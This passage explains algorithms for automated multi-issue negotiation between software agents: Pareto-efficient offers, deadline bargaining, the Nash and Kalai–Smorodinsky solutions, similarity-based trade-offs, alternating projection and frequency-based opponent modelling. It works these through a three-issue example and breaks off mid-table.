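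With this step added, the offer A chooses is always Pareto efficient. Call that offer P, and suppose another offer Q were a Pareto improvement on it. Q would be worth at least as much to A as P, so it would also meet the target and A would have considered it. If B preferred Q to P, then P would not be the best offer for B, and A would not have chosen it. If B were indifferent, Q would have to be better for A, and A would have chosen Q when breaking the tie. Both cases contradict A's choice of P, so no such Q exists.

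The proof doesn't depend on weights or divisibility, so it also holds when issues interact or options are fixed. It requires only that a best offer exists, which is certain when the number of offers is finite.

The converse also holds. Any efficient offer is the answer for at least one target, namely the utility that the offer gives A. Nothing that meets this target can be better for B, or as good for B and better for A, since that would be a Pareto improvement. A can therefore trace the whole frontier by raising its target from 0 to 100. With divisible issues, the most that B can get is

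100 − 0.4T for targets up to 50

130 − T for targets from 50 to 80

250 − 2.5T for targets from 80 to 100

The slopes are B's losses in the table above. B loses 10 when the target rises from 50 to 60, and 25 when it rises from 80 to 90.

### Bargaining with a deadline

So far, A has freely chosen a target value for itself and then picked the offer best for B among those that meet it. In *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2006) study agents who consider only their own gain, and find that they also reach the Pareto frontier. Two agents, a and b, take turns proposing how to divide several issues, each modelled as a pie of size 1. The other agent must accept or reject the whole package. After each rejection, every pie shrinks to a fraction δ of its size, because goods perish or prices rise. If the agents do not agree within n rounds, both get nothing. In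 the simplest version, each agent knows n, δ and the weights the other places on the issues.

The agents reason backwards from the deadline. In the last round, the agent receiving the offer gets nothing if it refuses, so the proposer can keep everything. The model assumes that the other agent accepts an offer of nothing, though in practice the proposer would have to add a little. In the round before, the receiving agent can wait one round and take everything itself, so it refuses any offer worth less to it than waiting. The proposer therefore offers exactly that much. With several issues, many packages match this value, and the proposer picks the one that is best for itself. The agents repeat this calculation back to the first round, when one proposes and the other accepts.

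The proposer here fixes the other agent's utility and maximises its own, which reverses A's problem of fixing a minimum for itself and maximising B's utility. The solution uses the same ratios. The proposer starts with all the issues and gives them away in order, beginning with the one on which its own weight is lowest relative to the other agent's, until the other agent reaches the fixed utility. This is a greedy algorithm, meaning that it takes the best available step each time and never revises an earlier one. The time to compute the first offer grows only in proportion to the number of issues times the number of rounds.

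Suppose A and B bargain this way over two rounds with δ = 0.5, and A goes first. If B waited, it could get all three issues at half their size, worth 50 to it. A therefore gives up issue 3, which is worth 50 to B and only 20 to A. The outcome is (1, 1, 0), with 80 for A and 50 for B. If B goes first, it has to give A 50, so it gives up issue 1. The outcome is (1, 0, 0), the same package that a considerate A would choose with a target of 50.

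Fatima and colleagues prove that the outcome is Pareto-efficient. The proposer chooses the best package for itself that gives the other agent its required utility, so no alternative can help the proposer without hurting the other agent. Nor can an alternative help the other agent while leaving the proposer equally well off. If one did, the proposer could take a small share of some issue from the other agent and do better than with its chosen package, while still giving the other agent its required utility. Their formula requires the other agent to get exactly that utility, which doesn't affect the result here because the issues are divisible and both agents put some weight on all of them.

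### Settling issues together or separately

The proposer can trade one issue against another only if both are in the same package. Fatima and colleagues compare the package deal, which allows such trades, with a simultaneous procedure in which the agents bargain over separate groups of issues at the same time but independently. Their example has three issues, two rounds and δ = 0.5. Agent a, who goes first, weights the issues 1, 2 and 3, while agent b weights them 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

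Suppose the agents put issues 1 and 2 in one group and issue 3 in another. In the first group, b could get 0.75 by waiting, so a gives it three-quarters of issue 1 and keeps the rest of issue 1 and all of issue 2, which are worth 2.25 to a. In the second group, they split issue 3 equally, which gives a 1.5 and b 0.125. In total, a gets 3.75 and b gets 0.875. Under a package deal, b must again get 0.875, but a can now provide all of it from issue 1. It gives up seven-eighths of that issue and keeps everything else, which raises its utility to 5.125. In the separate negotiations, a also had to give b half of issue 3, which a values 12 times as highly as b does.

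In this example b gains nothing from the package deal, because there are only two rounds. What b is owed depends on what it could get by taking everything in the last round, and that is worth the same under either procedure. With more rounds, b's alternative to accepting is to propose an efficient package of its own, so b also benefits. The same model gives these results for A and B, again with δ = 0.5 and A going first:

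| Rounds | Issues settled separately: A, B | Package deal: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |
| 2 | 50, 50 | 80, 50 |
| 3 | 75, 25 | 84, 40 |
| 4 | 62.5, 37.5 | 83.2, 42 |

With two rounds, settling the issues separately produces the even split (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Neither agent has made a mistake, and the outcome on each issue is efficient on its own, but the three outcomes together are inefficient.

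Fatima and colleagues conclude that the package deal is best for both agents however the issues are grouped. Settling the issues one after another is worst for both, because the later pies shrink while the agents are still negotiating the earlier ones. The ranking is the same when agents are unsure of each other's weights. In *On efficient procedures for multi-issue negotiation*, Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2006) also find the package deal best for each party when agents are unsure of each other's deadlines. These results all assume that agents calculate perfectly. People may find it hard to keep ten issues in mind at once, and the model doesn't account for that difficulty.

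### When an issue must go entirely to one side

The ratio rule may require a party to take a fraction of an issue, but many issues cannot be divided. Suppose there are two issues, each of which must go entirely to one party. A values them at 40 and 60, and B at 30 and 70. A's ratio is higher on issue 1, so to reach a target of 60 under the rule, A would keep that issue and a third of issue 2. If A rounds up and keeps both issues, B gets nothing. A should instead keep only issue 2, which gives A exactly 60 and B 30.

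That package is efficient, but A could not have found it by maximising a weighted sum of the two utilities, a common way of searching for efficient offers. Giving A only issue 1 yields 40 for A and 70 for B, and giving A both issues yields 100 and 0. The weighted sum is higher for 60 and 30 than for the first alternative only if A's utility has more than two-thirds of the total weight, and higher than for the second only if it has less than three-sevenths. No weighting meets both conditions, so a program meant to find the whole frontier should vary the target instead.

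*Approximate and Online Multi-Issue Negotiation*, by Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, applies their bargaining model to indivisible issues, such as tasks that one agent or the other must carry out. In their example, agent a values two issues at 3 and 1, and agent b values them at 1 and 5. There are two rounds with a discount factor of δ = 0.5, so b could get 3 by waiting. No offer can give b exactly 3, because b's possible utilities are 0, 1, 5 and 6. The constraint therefore has to be that b gets at least 3, and a proposes to keep issue 1 and give b issue 2. b then gets 5, which is 2 more than it could get by waiting.

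Finding the proposer's best package is now a version of the 0-1 knapsack problem, in which one chooses whole items to fit a weight limit. It is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Fatima and colleagues use an approximation that, like BIDS, builds its answer from stored solutions to smaller problems. Its computing time grows in proportion to n × m / ε², where m is the number of issues and ε is the relative error the user chooses to permit, so halving ε quadruples the time.

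They also consider issues that come up one at a time, when the agents must settle each one before they learn how much the next will matter. The proposer fixes a threshold in advance and gives away each issue on which the ratio of the other agent's weight to its own meets that threshold, until the other agent has what it is owed. The average shortfall compared with an agent that has full knowledge grows no faster than the square root of the number of issues.

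If several packages are equally good for the proposer, however, Fatima and colleagues let it pick any of them, on the grounds that the other agent also gets the same from each. This is correct when issues are divisible and the constraint holds exactly, but it can fail when each issue must go entirely to one side. Suppose a values both issues at 1, b values them at 1 and 5, and δ is 1/6, so that b must get at least 1. Agent a loses 1 whichever issue it gives up, but b gets 1 from the first and 5 from the second, so giving up the first is inefficient. The proposer should break such ties in the other agent's favour, just as A had to break them in its own favour when it maximised B's utility.

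### Which point on the frontier

A's target determines where on the frontier the parties end up, so a mediator who wants to recommend a single agreement needs a principle besides efficiency. The two best-known principles come from bargaining theory, in which theorists state the conditions a reasonable recommendation should meet and work out which agreement meets them.

Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, set four conditions in 1950. The agreement should be efficient. If the parties are in exactly the same position, they should gain equally. Changing the scale on which either party measures utility should make no difference. And if some offers that the parties would not have chosen become unavailable, the choice should stay the same. Only one rule meets all four. It picks the agreement with the highest value of

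(A's utility − A's reservation value) × (B's utility − B's reservation value)

Researchers call this quantity the Nash product. In the three-issue example both reservation values are 0, so the product is 50 × 80 = 4,000 at (1, 0, 0), 65 × 65 = 4,225 at (1, 0.5, 0) and 80 × 50 = 4,000 at (1, 1, 0). The rule therefore gives (1, 0.5, 0), where the product is largest even if the shares can take any value. Along the frontier, the product keeps rising as long as a move raises one party's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's.

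Nash's own example was a trade between Bill and Jack, who own various objects and have no money. Each object has a value to each of them:

| Object | Owner | Value to Bill | Value to Jack | Bill's value ÷ Jack's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 | 1 |
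| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

In Nash's solution, Bill ends up with the pen, box, toy and knife, and Jack with everything else. Bill gains 12 compared with not trading and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. *Nash's Bargaining Problem Reconsidered* describes it as odd that Bill gives up the ball, which is worth more to him than to Jack. He gives it up because the solution leaves him with the four objects that have the highest ratios of his value to Jack's, and the ball ranks fifth. If he kept it, his gain would rise to 14 and Jack's would fall to 4, reducing the product to 56. Comparing the ball's value to Bill with its value to Jack means little, since tripling all of Jack's values would make the ball worth more to Jack without changing the solution.

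Nash's last condition is the most disputed. Suppose a new regulation prevents A from having any of issue 3 or more than half of issue 2. The package (1, 0.5, 0) is still allowed, so Nash's rule still picks it. But A's best possible result has fallen from 100 to 65, while B's is still 100. B might reasonably argue that A should therefore expect less.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replace this condition with another: if the most that one party can get rises at every level the other might demand, that party must not end up with less. The resulting rule gives both parties the same fraction of the largest gain each could get without pushing the other below its reservation value, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Without the regulation, each party could get at most 100, and the rule gives each 65, the same as Nash's. With the regulation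 and divisible issues, it gives A 51.2 and B 78.8, which is about 79% of the best possible result for each.

Reservation values can also make the two rules give different results. If B has a rival offer worth 30, Nash's rule maximises the product of A's utility and B's gain over that offer. It selects (1, 0, 0), worth 50 to A and 80 to B. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, A can gain at most 88, since anything more would leave B with less than 30, and B can gain at most 70 over its rival offer. Each gets 63% of its maximum gain, which leaves A with 55.7 and B with 74.3. In this split, A takes all of issue 1 and 19% of issue 2. The rival offer raises B's utility by 15 under Nash's rule and by about 9 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

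Bargainers who have no interest in fairness may also reach Nash's solution. In the alternating-offers model, suppose the deadline is too distant to matter and δ is 0.9. A would open with a package worth 68.4 to itself and 61.6 to B, and B would open with the reverse. As δ approaches 1, delay barely reduces a package's value, the advantage of going first disappears, and both proposals approach 65 for each side. The economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed the version of this game with no deadline, and its outcome approaches the Nash solution in general as δ approaches 1. With δ = 0.5, each round of delay halves a package's value, and A's first-mover advantage keeps its payoff above 80 even in a long negotiation.

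### When there are only finitely many offers

Both rules were designed for parties who can reach every point between two agreements by dividing issues or drawing lots. If each of the three issues must go entirely to one side, (1, 0.5, 0) is no longer available, and the packages (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) tie for the highest Nash product, 4,000. Because the two parties are in mirror-image positions, Nash's conditions require equal gains, but no efficient package provides them. The parties could toss a coin between the two packages, which would give each an expected utility of 65, or a mediator could report both packages and let the parties choose. Mariotti (1998), in *Nash bargaining theory when the number of alternatives can be finite*, gives sets of conditions that only Nash's rule satisfies, even when the number of offers is finite.

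The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has a different problem, because there may be no offer that gives both parties the same fraction of their best possible gain. With the original 27 offers and a rival offer worth 30 to B, A can now get at most 80 while B still gets at least 30. The offer (1, 0, 0) gives A 62.5% of its best gain and B 71%, while (1, 0.5, 0) gives A 81% and B 50%. A natural adaptation is to choose the offer whose smaller percentage is highest, which is (1, 0, 0). Tanaka and Nagahisa (2002), in *An axiomatization of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, show that the rule can be justified for finite sets using an independence condition weaker than Nash's.

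If the list of offers is finite, the parties can also choose using only their rankings, without utilities. *Bargaining over a finite set of alternatives* (2007) shows that only two rules of this kind meet a basic set of requirements. Under one of them, the Unanimity Compromise, the parties go down their rankings together, from best to worst, until an offer has appeared in both. In the three-issue example, (1, 0.5, 0) is the only offer in both parties' top nine, so a mediator could recommend it without asking either party how they weight the issues. But the result depends on which offers are listed. Adding several slight variations of A's favourite package pushes (1, 0.5, 0) down A's ranking, and the parties may then meet at an offer that is better for A, even though their preferences have not changed.

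## Choosing by closeness to the other side's last offer

The ratio rule needs B's weights, which A usually does not know, but once bargaining has begun A can use B's last offer instead. B was willing to settle for that package, so a similar one has a fair chance of suiting B too. Among the offers that meet its target, A can therefore propose the one most similar to B's last offer.

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings base their trade-off method on this idea, and the fullest account is the journal version, *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations* (2002). They point out that if a seller asks £20 for a service, a buyer can guess that the seller would prefer £18 to £10 without knowing anything else about the seller. They chose this approach over estimating the probability of each preference the opponent might have. In a one-off encounter, an agent has no sound probabilities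 to start from and no time to correct them, and an agent that deals with many opponents would need a separate model of each.

### Measuring similarity

The method compares two packages issue by issue and takes a weighted average:

similarity = w1 × s1 + w2 × s2 + w3 × s3

Here s1 is 1 if the packages are identical on issue 1 and falls towards 0 the more they differ on it. The weights sum to 1 and are A's estimates of how much each issue matters to B. If A can't estimate this, it makes the weights equal. The paper calls this fuzzy similarity because two packages can be alike to any degree, not just the same or different.

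For A and B, the similarity on an issue can be 1 minus the difference between the two shares. Suppose A has a target of 50 and uses equal weights. The table compares A's three tied offers with two offers that B might have made.

| A's tied offer | B's utility | Similarity to (0.5, 0, 0) | Similarity to (0, 0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 80 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
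| (0, 1, 1) | 20 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

If B last offered (0.5, 0, 0), A replies with (1, 0, 0), which is worth 80 to B and is the best of the three for B. If B last offered (0, 0.5, 0), A replies with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is worth only 50 to B. B's two offers are its second and third choices, worth 90 and 85 to it, so an agent like MiCRO, which works down its own ranking, would propose one right after the other. A's reply to the second would be much worse for B than its reply to the first, although B's preferences had not changed.

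Using B's true weights (0.2, 0.3 and 0.5) does not solve the second case, because (1, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have a similarity of 0.65 to (0, 0.5, 0). Under (1, 0, 0), B would lose 20 on issue 1 and gain 15 on issue 2 compared with its own offer. The similarity formula measures only the size of each change, not its direction, so the gain lowers the offer's similarity just as a loss would.

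The problem arises because B's offer is inefficient. B could have kept its 85 and given A 37.5 instead of 15 by offering (0.75, 0, 0). If B's last offer is efficient, A knows B's true weights and the issues are divisible, then the tied offer most similar to B's last offer is also the best one for B. A can then reach its target by taking more of some issues, in the order of the ratio rule, without giving anything back. Every difference between B's offer and that reply is a loss to B, so the smallest weighted difference is also the smallest loss.

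Some issues, such as colour, have no natural scale, so Faratin and colleagues score each colour from 0 to 1 for warmth, luminosity and visibility. A car buyer who weights these criteria at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would give yellow and violet a similarity of 0.27, mainly because yellow is warm and violet is cold. In the conference version of the paper, the criterion on which two options were least alike decided their overall similarity. The journal version uses a weighted average, because under the earlier rule two options that matched on nine criteria out of ten would count as very different.

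### Climbing from the other side's offer to the target

With many issues, too many offers tie in value to compare them all, so Faratin and colleagues build the reply step by step, starting from the opponent's last offer.

1. The program works out how much more its own last offer is worth to it than the opponent's, and divides that gap into S equal steps.
2. It generates N random candidates, each worth one step more to it than the opponent's offer. To make a candidate, it divides the step's gain at random among the issues.
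3. It keeps the candidate most similar to the opponent's offer.
4. It generates N new candidates from that one, each worth a further step, and repeats until it reaches its target.

Suppose B has offered (0.5, 0, 0), which is worth 25 to A, and A wants to reach 50 in five equal steps, so each step must add 5. The first candidates might include (0.6, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.17, 0) and (0.54, 0.05, 0.075). With equal weights, A keeps the first, which changes B's offer least. Five such steps would lead to (1, 0, 0). In practice, a random division of the gain rarely puts all of it on one issue, so the search needs many candidates to come close to this path.

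On average, the running time grows in proportion to the number of issues. The search is guaranteed to land very near the target only if at least one issue is continuous. In the service negotiations that Faratin and colleagues had in mind, that issue is price.

The published procedure only adds to the proposer's score on an issue, so A's reply never gives B more of anything than B asked for. After (0, 0.5, 0), A cannot reach (1, 0, 0), because it would have to give back half of issue 2. If the issues are divisible, the most similar offer A can make is (0.7, 0.5, 0), which is worth 71 to B. This is a much smaller mistake than (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), but B still loses 9 because it asked for the wrong thing.

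In the paper's example, a car dealer has proposed a green car for £27,000 in ten weeks, and the customer asks for a yellow one at £21,000, immediately. With one step and three candidates, the dealer might consider yellow at £28,132 in five weeks, red at £26,568 in twelve weeks, and violet at £28,506 in seven weeks. All three are worth 0.558 to the dealer, about the same as the opening proposal. The yellow car is the most similar to the customer's request, with a score of 0.84, but the red one is close behind. A customer who cared about little besides price would prefer the red car, which is £1,564 cheaper. The dealer could not learn this from the similarity calculation, which used the dealer's own weights because the customer's were unknown.

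### How much the proposer needs to know

Faratin and colleagues tested the search on their four-issue service negotiations. In the first experiments, a program called the player made a single new offer to an opponent, worth as much to the player as its previous one. The researchers varied the amount of search, using 5, 100 or 200 candidates per step and either 1 step or 40. They also varied the weights in the similarity formula:

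- the opponent's exact weights
- weights in the right order but with the wrong sizes
- weights drawn at random
- equal weights of 0.25 each

The conference version says the program has no information about the opponent's weights in the random condition, while the journal version says the weights came from a normal distribution. For comparison, the researchers ran a search that kept a random candidate at each step.

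With five candidates per step, the player's new offer was usually worth less to the opponent than its previous one, and never worth more. A single large step with 100 candidates improved the offer only when the program had the exact weights. The opponent did better with 100 candidates and 40 steps, and doubling the candidates to 200 added little. Choosing by similarity beat choosing at random in nearly all conditions.

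Agents that knew only the order of the opponent's weights did about as well as agents that knew the weights themselves, and agents that used random weights did worst. Faratin and colleagues therefore advise an agent to use equal weights if it doesn't know the order, and to adjust them only as it learns more. In the three-issue example, a bad guess can be worse than no guess. After B offers (0.5, 0, 0), A uses equal weights and offers (1, 0, 0), which gives B 80. If A wrongly guessed that B's weights were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, it would find (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) more similar to B's offer, and B would get 50.

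The evidence for the finding about order is limited. The journal version says that the results come from single cases and do not measure long-run performance. Faratin and colleagues also explain that their ordered weights had to lie between the true weights and equal weights, so the ordered weights could not be far wrong.

The preferences in the test also made order unusually informative:

| Issue | Player's weight | Opponent's weight | Player's weight ÷ opponent's |
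|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Quality | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Time | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Penalty | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

By the ratio rule, the player should keep quality and time first, then penalty, then price. Any weights that put the opponent's issues in the right order lead to the same ranking, except that they may separate quality from time. That error would not make the opponent worse off, because the true ratios for those two issues are equal. Knowing the order of the opponent's issues was enough here because the two sides' priorities were nearly opposite.

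A learns much less from the order of B's priorities when it matches A's own. Suppose A knows that B, like A, cares most about issue 1 and least about issue 3. A should keep issue 1 and give up the others if B's weights are 40, 35 and 25, but do the reverse if they are 70, 20 and 10, as in an earlier example. Weighting the issues equally would also mislead A in the second case. If B opened by demanding everything, the most similar offer worth 50 to A would be (1, 0, 0), because taking its own most valuable issue reaches A's target with the smallest total change.

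### Alternating tied moves with concessions

If neither party ever lowers its target, they may search for ever without finding a package that satisfies both. A strategy based on similarity therefore needs a rule for when to concede. Faratin and colleagues compared four:

- *Responsive* agents concede with every offer.
- *Smart* agents move among tied offers until the two sides' offers stop getting closer, then lower their target by 0.05 and continue.
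- *Serial* agents alternate between tied moves and concessions.
- *Random* agents choose between the two by chance.

All of them used equal weights, 100 candidates, 40 steps and a deadline of 20 offers. Two smart agents achieved the highest joint gain, which the paper plots without giving a number. The results for the other pairings are as follows.

| Pairing | Joint gain |
|---|---|
| Smart, serial | 1.27 |
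| Serial, serial | 1.18 |
| Smart, random | 1.146 |
| Smart, responsive | 1.11 |
| Serial, responsive | 1.076 |
| Random, responsive | 1.06 |
| Random, random | 0.99 |

Each side's utility runs from 0 to 1, so splitting every issue evenly would give a joint gain of 1. Giving each issue entirely to the side that weights it more heavily would give 1.6. Two random agents did no better than an even split, and a smart agent paired with a serial one achieved about 45% of the possible improvement over an even split.

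Two smart agents took longer to find the extra value. They needed 19 rounds according to the journal version (20 according to the conference version), just inside the deadline, while a serial agent paired with a responsive one needed 12. With a shorter deadline, the two smart agents might have run out of time. The results come from one run per pairing, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little, but Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov reproduced the results in the same four-issue setting in *Let's dans! An analytic framework of negotiation dynamics and strategies*.

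A fixed concession of 0.05 does not adjust to the time left. Ros and Sierra (2006), in *A Negotiation Meta Strategy Combining Trade-off and Concession Moves*, keep the tied moves but let the size of each concession depend on the remaining time and the opponent's behavior. Their agent concedes when the opponent's latest offer is worth no more to it than the previous one. In their example, an agent demanding 0.8 receives offers worth 0.2, 0.334 and then 0.329. It makes tied moves after the first two and lowers its demand to 0.751 after the third.

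Ros and Sierra also change the order in which the program searches the issues. The original program goes through them in a fixed order, adding random amounts until it has gained enough, so it is more likely to change the issues near the start of the list. Ros and Sierra start with the issues that the opponent has varied most, assuming that people hold firm on what matters to them. They measure this variation by averaging the change in each issue between the opponent's successive offers and dividing by the issue's range.

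If B moves from (0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0, 0), A takes more of issue 1 under this rule, which is the right choice. If B instead moves to (0, 0.5, 0), A starts with issue 2. A then takes all of issue 2 and enough of issue 1 to reach 50, which leads to (0.4, 1, 0), worth 62 to B. Reaching 50 through issue 1 alone would have given B 71. An agent that looked at more of B's offers could estimate B's weights better.

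### The nearest point on an indifference surface

When every issue is continuous, A can search its surface of tied offers for the point with the shortest straight-line distance to B's last offer. *A Decentralized Model for Multi-attribute Negotiations* (Sycara, Lai and Li, 2006) proposed a method of this kind that needs no mediator. *A Decentralized Model for Automated Multi-attribute Negotiations with Incomplete Information* (Lai, Sycara and Li, 2008) developed it further for agents with complex preferences. In each round, the proposer finds the point on its surface nearest to the best offer it received in the previous round. It offers this point along with several others chosen at random nearby, and the other side can pick the best of them or reject them all. In the reported experiments, agents generally reached agreements close to the Pareto frontier.

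If A again wants 50 and B has offered (0.5, 0, 0), with all shares divisible, the shortest route from B's offer to A's surface runs at a right angle to the surface. This means raising A's shares in proportion to its weights, 50, 30 and 20. A needs 25 more, which takes it to about (0.83, 0.20, 0.13). That offer is worth 71 to B, while (1, 0, 0) would be worth 80. Straight-line distance treats all issues alike, so A has taken a little of issue 3, which matters a great deal to B. If B had offered (0, 0.5, 0), the nearest point would be about (0.46, 0.78, 0.18), which is worth only 58 to B.

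So a single reply is often far from the best. The method does better over several rounds, because B can use it too. Suppose that B, having offered (0.5, 0, 0), now wants 80. It answers A's reply with the nearest package worth 80 to itself, about (0.78, 0.13, 0.01), and A answers that with the nearest package worth 50 to A. A's first three replies are worth 70.9, 74.7 and 76.1 to B. If the exchange continued, their value to B would approach 80, and the only package worth 80 to B and 50 to A is (1, 0, 0). A would have raised B's utility by about 9 without lowering its own or learning B's weights.

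This suggests why the experiments came so close to the frontier. If both sides start with high targets, lower them in small steps and exchange enough offers at each level, they will agree at about the point where their targets first become compatible. No other package can be much better for both, because they would have agreed on it earlier, when their targets were higher.

### Reaching an agreement and reaching the frontier

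With one issue, a seller who will accept £90 and a buyer who will pay £100 are sure to find a deal if both concede far enough. With several issues, two parties may concede as far as they can and still miss a deal that both would accept. Suppose neither A nor B will accept less than 50, and both have already conceded that far. A proposes (0, 1, 1), which is worth 20 to B, and B proposes (0, 0, 1), which is worth 20 to A. Both refuse, although (1, 0.5, 0) would give them 65 each.

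Choosing by similarity with equal weights does not help if each issue can only be set to 0, 0.5 or 1. When B proposes (0, 0, 1), A replies with (0, 1, 1), the most similar of the offers worth 50 to A. Among the offers worth 50 to B, the most similar to A's reply is (0, 0, 1) again, so A and B repeat these two proposals until one of them gives up.

Zheng, Chakraborty and colleagues (2013), in *Automated Bilateral Multiple-issue Negotiation with No Information about the Opponent*, proved that two agents who keep proposing the nearest acceptable point, a method called alternating projection, can avoid such a deadlock. Zheng, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *Multiagent Negotiation on Multiple Issues with Incomplete Information*, extended the result to any number of agents. They take turns, and each one averages everybody's latest offers and proposes the nearest package that meets its current target.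 The agents need to know nothing about one another's utilities, but the proof has several conditions:

- Every issue is continuous.
- Each agent's utility function is strictly concave, so that a mixture of two equally good packages is better than either.
- Some package is acceptable to everyone and stays acceptable if any of its terms changes slightly.
- The agents all keep to the method and concede as far as their reservation values if necessary.

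The agents do not have to concede at the same speed or on the same schedule. Zheng, Chakraborty and colleagues (2016) stress this in *Automated Multilateral Negotiation on Multiple Issues with Private Information* as an advance on earlier mathematics, which dealt with two fixed sets of points. A negotiation may involve more than two sets, and each grows as its agent concedes.

The argument is easiest to follow with two agents. Let z be a package that both would now accept. When A replaces B's offer y with the nearest point p that meets A's target, geometry guarantees that

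(distance from p to z)² ≤ (distance from y to z)² − (distance from y to p)²

Each reply is therefore closer to z than the offer it answers, and the further A has to move from B's offer, the more the distance to z falls. The squared distance cannot fall below zero, so the moves must shrink towards zero. Since each move is the gap between the two sides' offers, the offers come together. If all the agents reach their reservation values in finite time, they also agree in finite time, to within whatever small error they allow. The inequality requires the set of acceptable packages to have no gaps or dents, so fixed options can break the guarantee.

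The theorem guarantees that the agents will agree, but not that their agreement will be efficient. Suppose A and B are deadlocked at 50 as before, but can now divide the issues. (Their utilities are not strictly concave, but the geometry still works.) After B offers (0, 0, 1), A moves to about (0.44, 0.26, 1), B responds, and over many rounds they converge on about (0.63, 0.19, 0.63). That gives each of them 50, which is 15 less than under (1, 0.5, 0) and no better than splitting every issue evenly. They conceded too much before exploring the offers at higher targets. The speed of concession can affect how much they lose, though not whether they agree.

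In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, negotiations between two agents took 72 rounds on average and reached about 93% of the highest possible Nash product. Negotiations among three to nine agents reached between 88% and 90%. They used this measure because they knew of no computationally efficient way to find the whole frontier with many issues. However, an agreement can score below the maximum either because it is inefficient or because it divides the gains unevenly. In the three-issue example, (1, 0, 0) is efficient but scores 95% because the division is uneven. An average of 93% could therefore come from efficient but uneven agreements, slightly inefficient ones, or a mixture.

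Each simulated agent also lowered its target by the smallest improvement it had seen in any other agent's recent offers. Zheng and colleagues argue that this rule makes it rational to keep conceding, because an agent that stops may bring the whole negotiation to a halt. In one simulation with five agents, one stopped conceding partway through, the others soon stopped as well, and they never agreed, although acceptable packages existed. This shows that refusing to concede is risky, but not that an agent would lose by conceding a little more slowly than the rest.

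Lai and Sycara (2009), in *A Generic Framework for Automated Multi-Attribute Negotiation*, listed efficiency, incomplete information and the amount of computation as three problems that needed more work. An earlier model, from Lai, Sycara and Li (2007), *A Pareto Optimal Model for Automated Multi-attribute Negotiations*, treats efficiency as a separate task. The agents make base offers along an agreed line through the space of packages, then search for Pareto improvements on each one. The outcome approaches the Pareto frontier in the limit.

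### When closeness is a poor guide

All these methods assume that B values packages more highly the closer they are to its own last offer. Hindriks and colleagues call an issue predictable if an outsider can reasonably guess the general shape of the other side's preferences. Price is usually predictable, since sellers want more and buyers want to pay less, but colour often isn't. The dealer's program would treat orange as a near substitute for yellow because both are warm, but a customer buying a taxi might need yellow and find every other colour equally useless.

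In the original experiments, each side could predict the other's preferences on all four issues. Hindriks and colleagues also studied a used-car negotiation in which the seller could predict the buyer's preferences, but the buyer could predict the seller's only on price. They report that, in earlier tests, a strategy that relied on such predictions could perform much worse when the predictions were wrong.

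Closeness also depends on how the proposer measures each issue. The car dealer's formulas measure price against £40,000 and delivery against 28 weeks, so before weighting, a difference of £4,000 counts as much as one of 2.8 weeks. If the dealer had measured price against the £17,000 range it was willing to negotiate over, the same £4,000 would have counted more than twice as much. With straight-line distance, too, measuring delivery in days instead of weeks changes which package is nearest, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Scaling every issue from 0 to 1 removes the units, but the result still depends on the range the proposer assigns to each issue.

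Finally, the two sides may want the same thing on some issue. Hindriks and colleagues take an example from Raiffa, in which a police officers' union and a city disagreed about nearly everything but both wanted to dismiss the police commissioner. If the city's last offer had kept the commissioner, a union choosing by similarity would have treated dismissal as a departure from the city's wishes. Conceding on such an issue also makes both sides worse off. In earlier experiments that Hindriks and colleagues describe, both people and a concession-based program made such moves, though people made fewer.

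## Estimating what the other side cares about

After a few rounds, A can draw on several of B's offers instead of only the last one. An opponent model combines them into an estimate of B's utility function, which A can use to rank its tied offers. The estimate doesn't always have to be precise. If b1 is B's weight on issue 1, out of 100, then of the three offers worth 50 to A, (1, 0, 0) is worth 100 − b1 to B, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is worth 50, and (0, 1, 1) is worth b1. B's favourite is (1, 0, 0) if b1 is below 50 and (0, 1, 1) if it is above, so A only has to work out whether issue 1 matters more to B than the other two issues together.

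### Counting what the other side changes

The frequency method assumes that B rarely changes its position on issues it cares about, and that it proposes the options it likes more often than the others. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, describe several versions from agents built for ANAC. A simple one, close to the version in an agent called HardHeaded, has four steps:

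1. Give every issue one point.
2. Each time B makes a new offer, add a point to every issue on which B has kept the same option.
3. Divide each issue's points by the total to get its weight.
4. Score each option by the number of times B has proposed it, divided by the count for B's most frequent option on that issue.

Suppose B has made these four offers:

| B's offer | B's utility | A's utility | Issues B left unchanged |
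|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 100 | 0 | |
| (0.5, 0, 0) | 90 | 25 | 2 and 3 |
| (0, 0.5, 0) | 85 | 15 | 3 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 75 | 40 | 2 and 3 |

The issues now have 1, 3 and 4 points, so A estimates B's weights at 12.5, 37.5 and 50. The true weights are 20, 30 and 50. On issues 1 and 2, B has proposed 0 and 0.5 twice each, so both options score 1 and the option 1 scores 0. On issue 3, B has only ever proposed 0, so that option scores 1 and the other two score 0. A can now rank its tied offers:

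| A's tied offer | Estimated utility for B | B's true utility |
|---|---|---|
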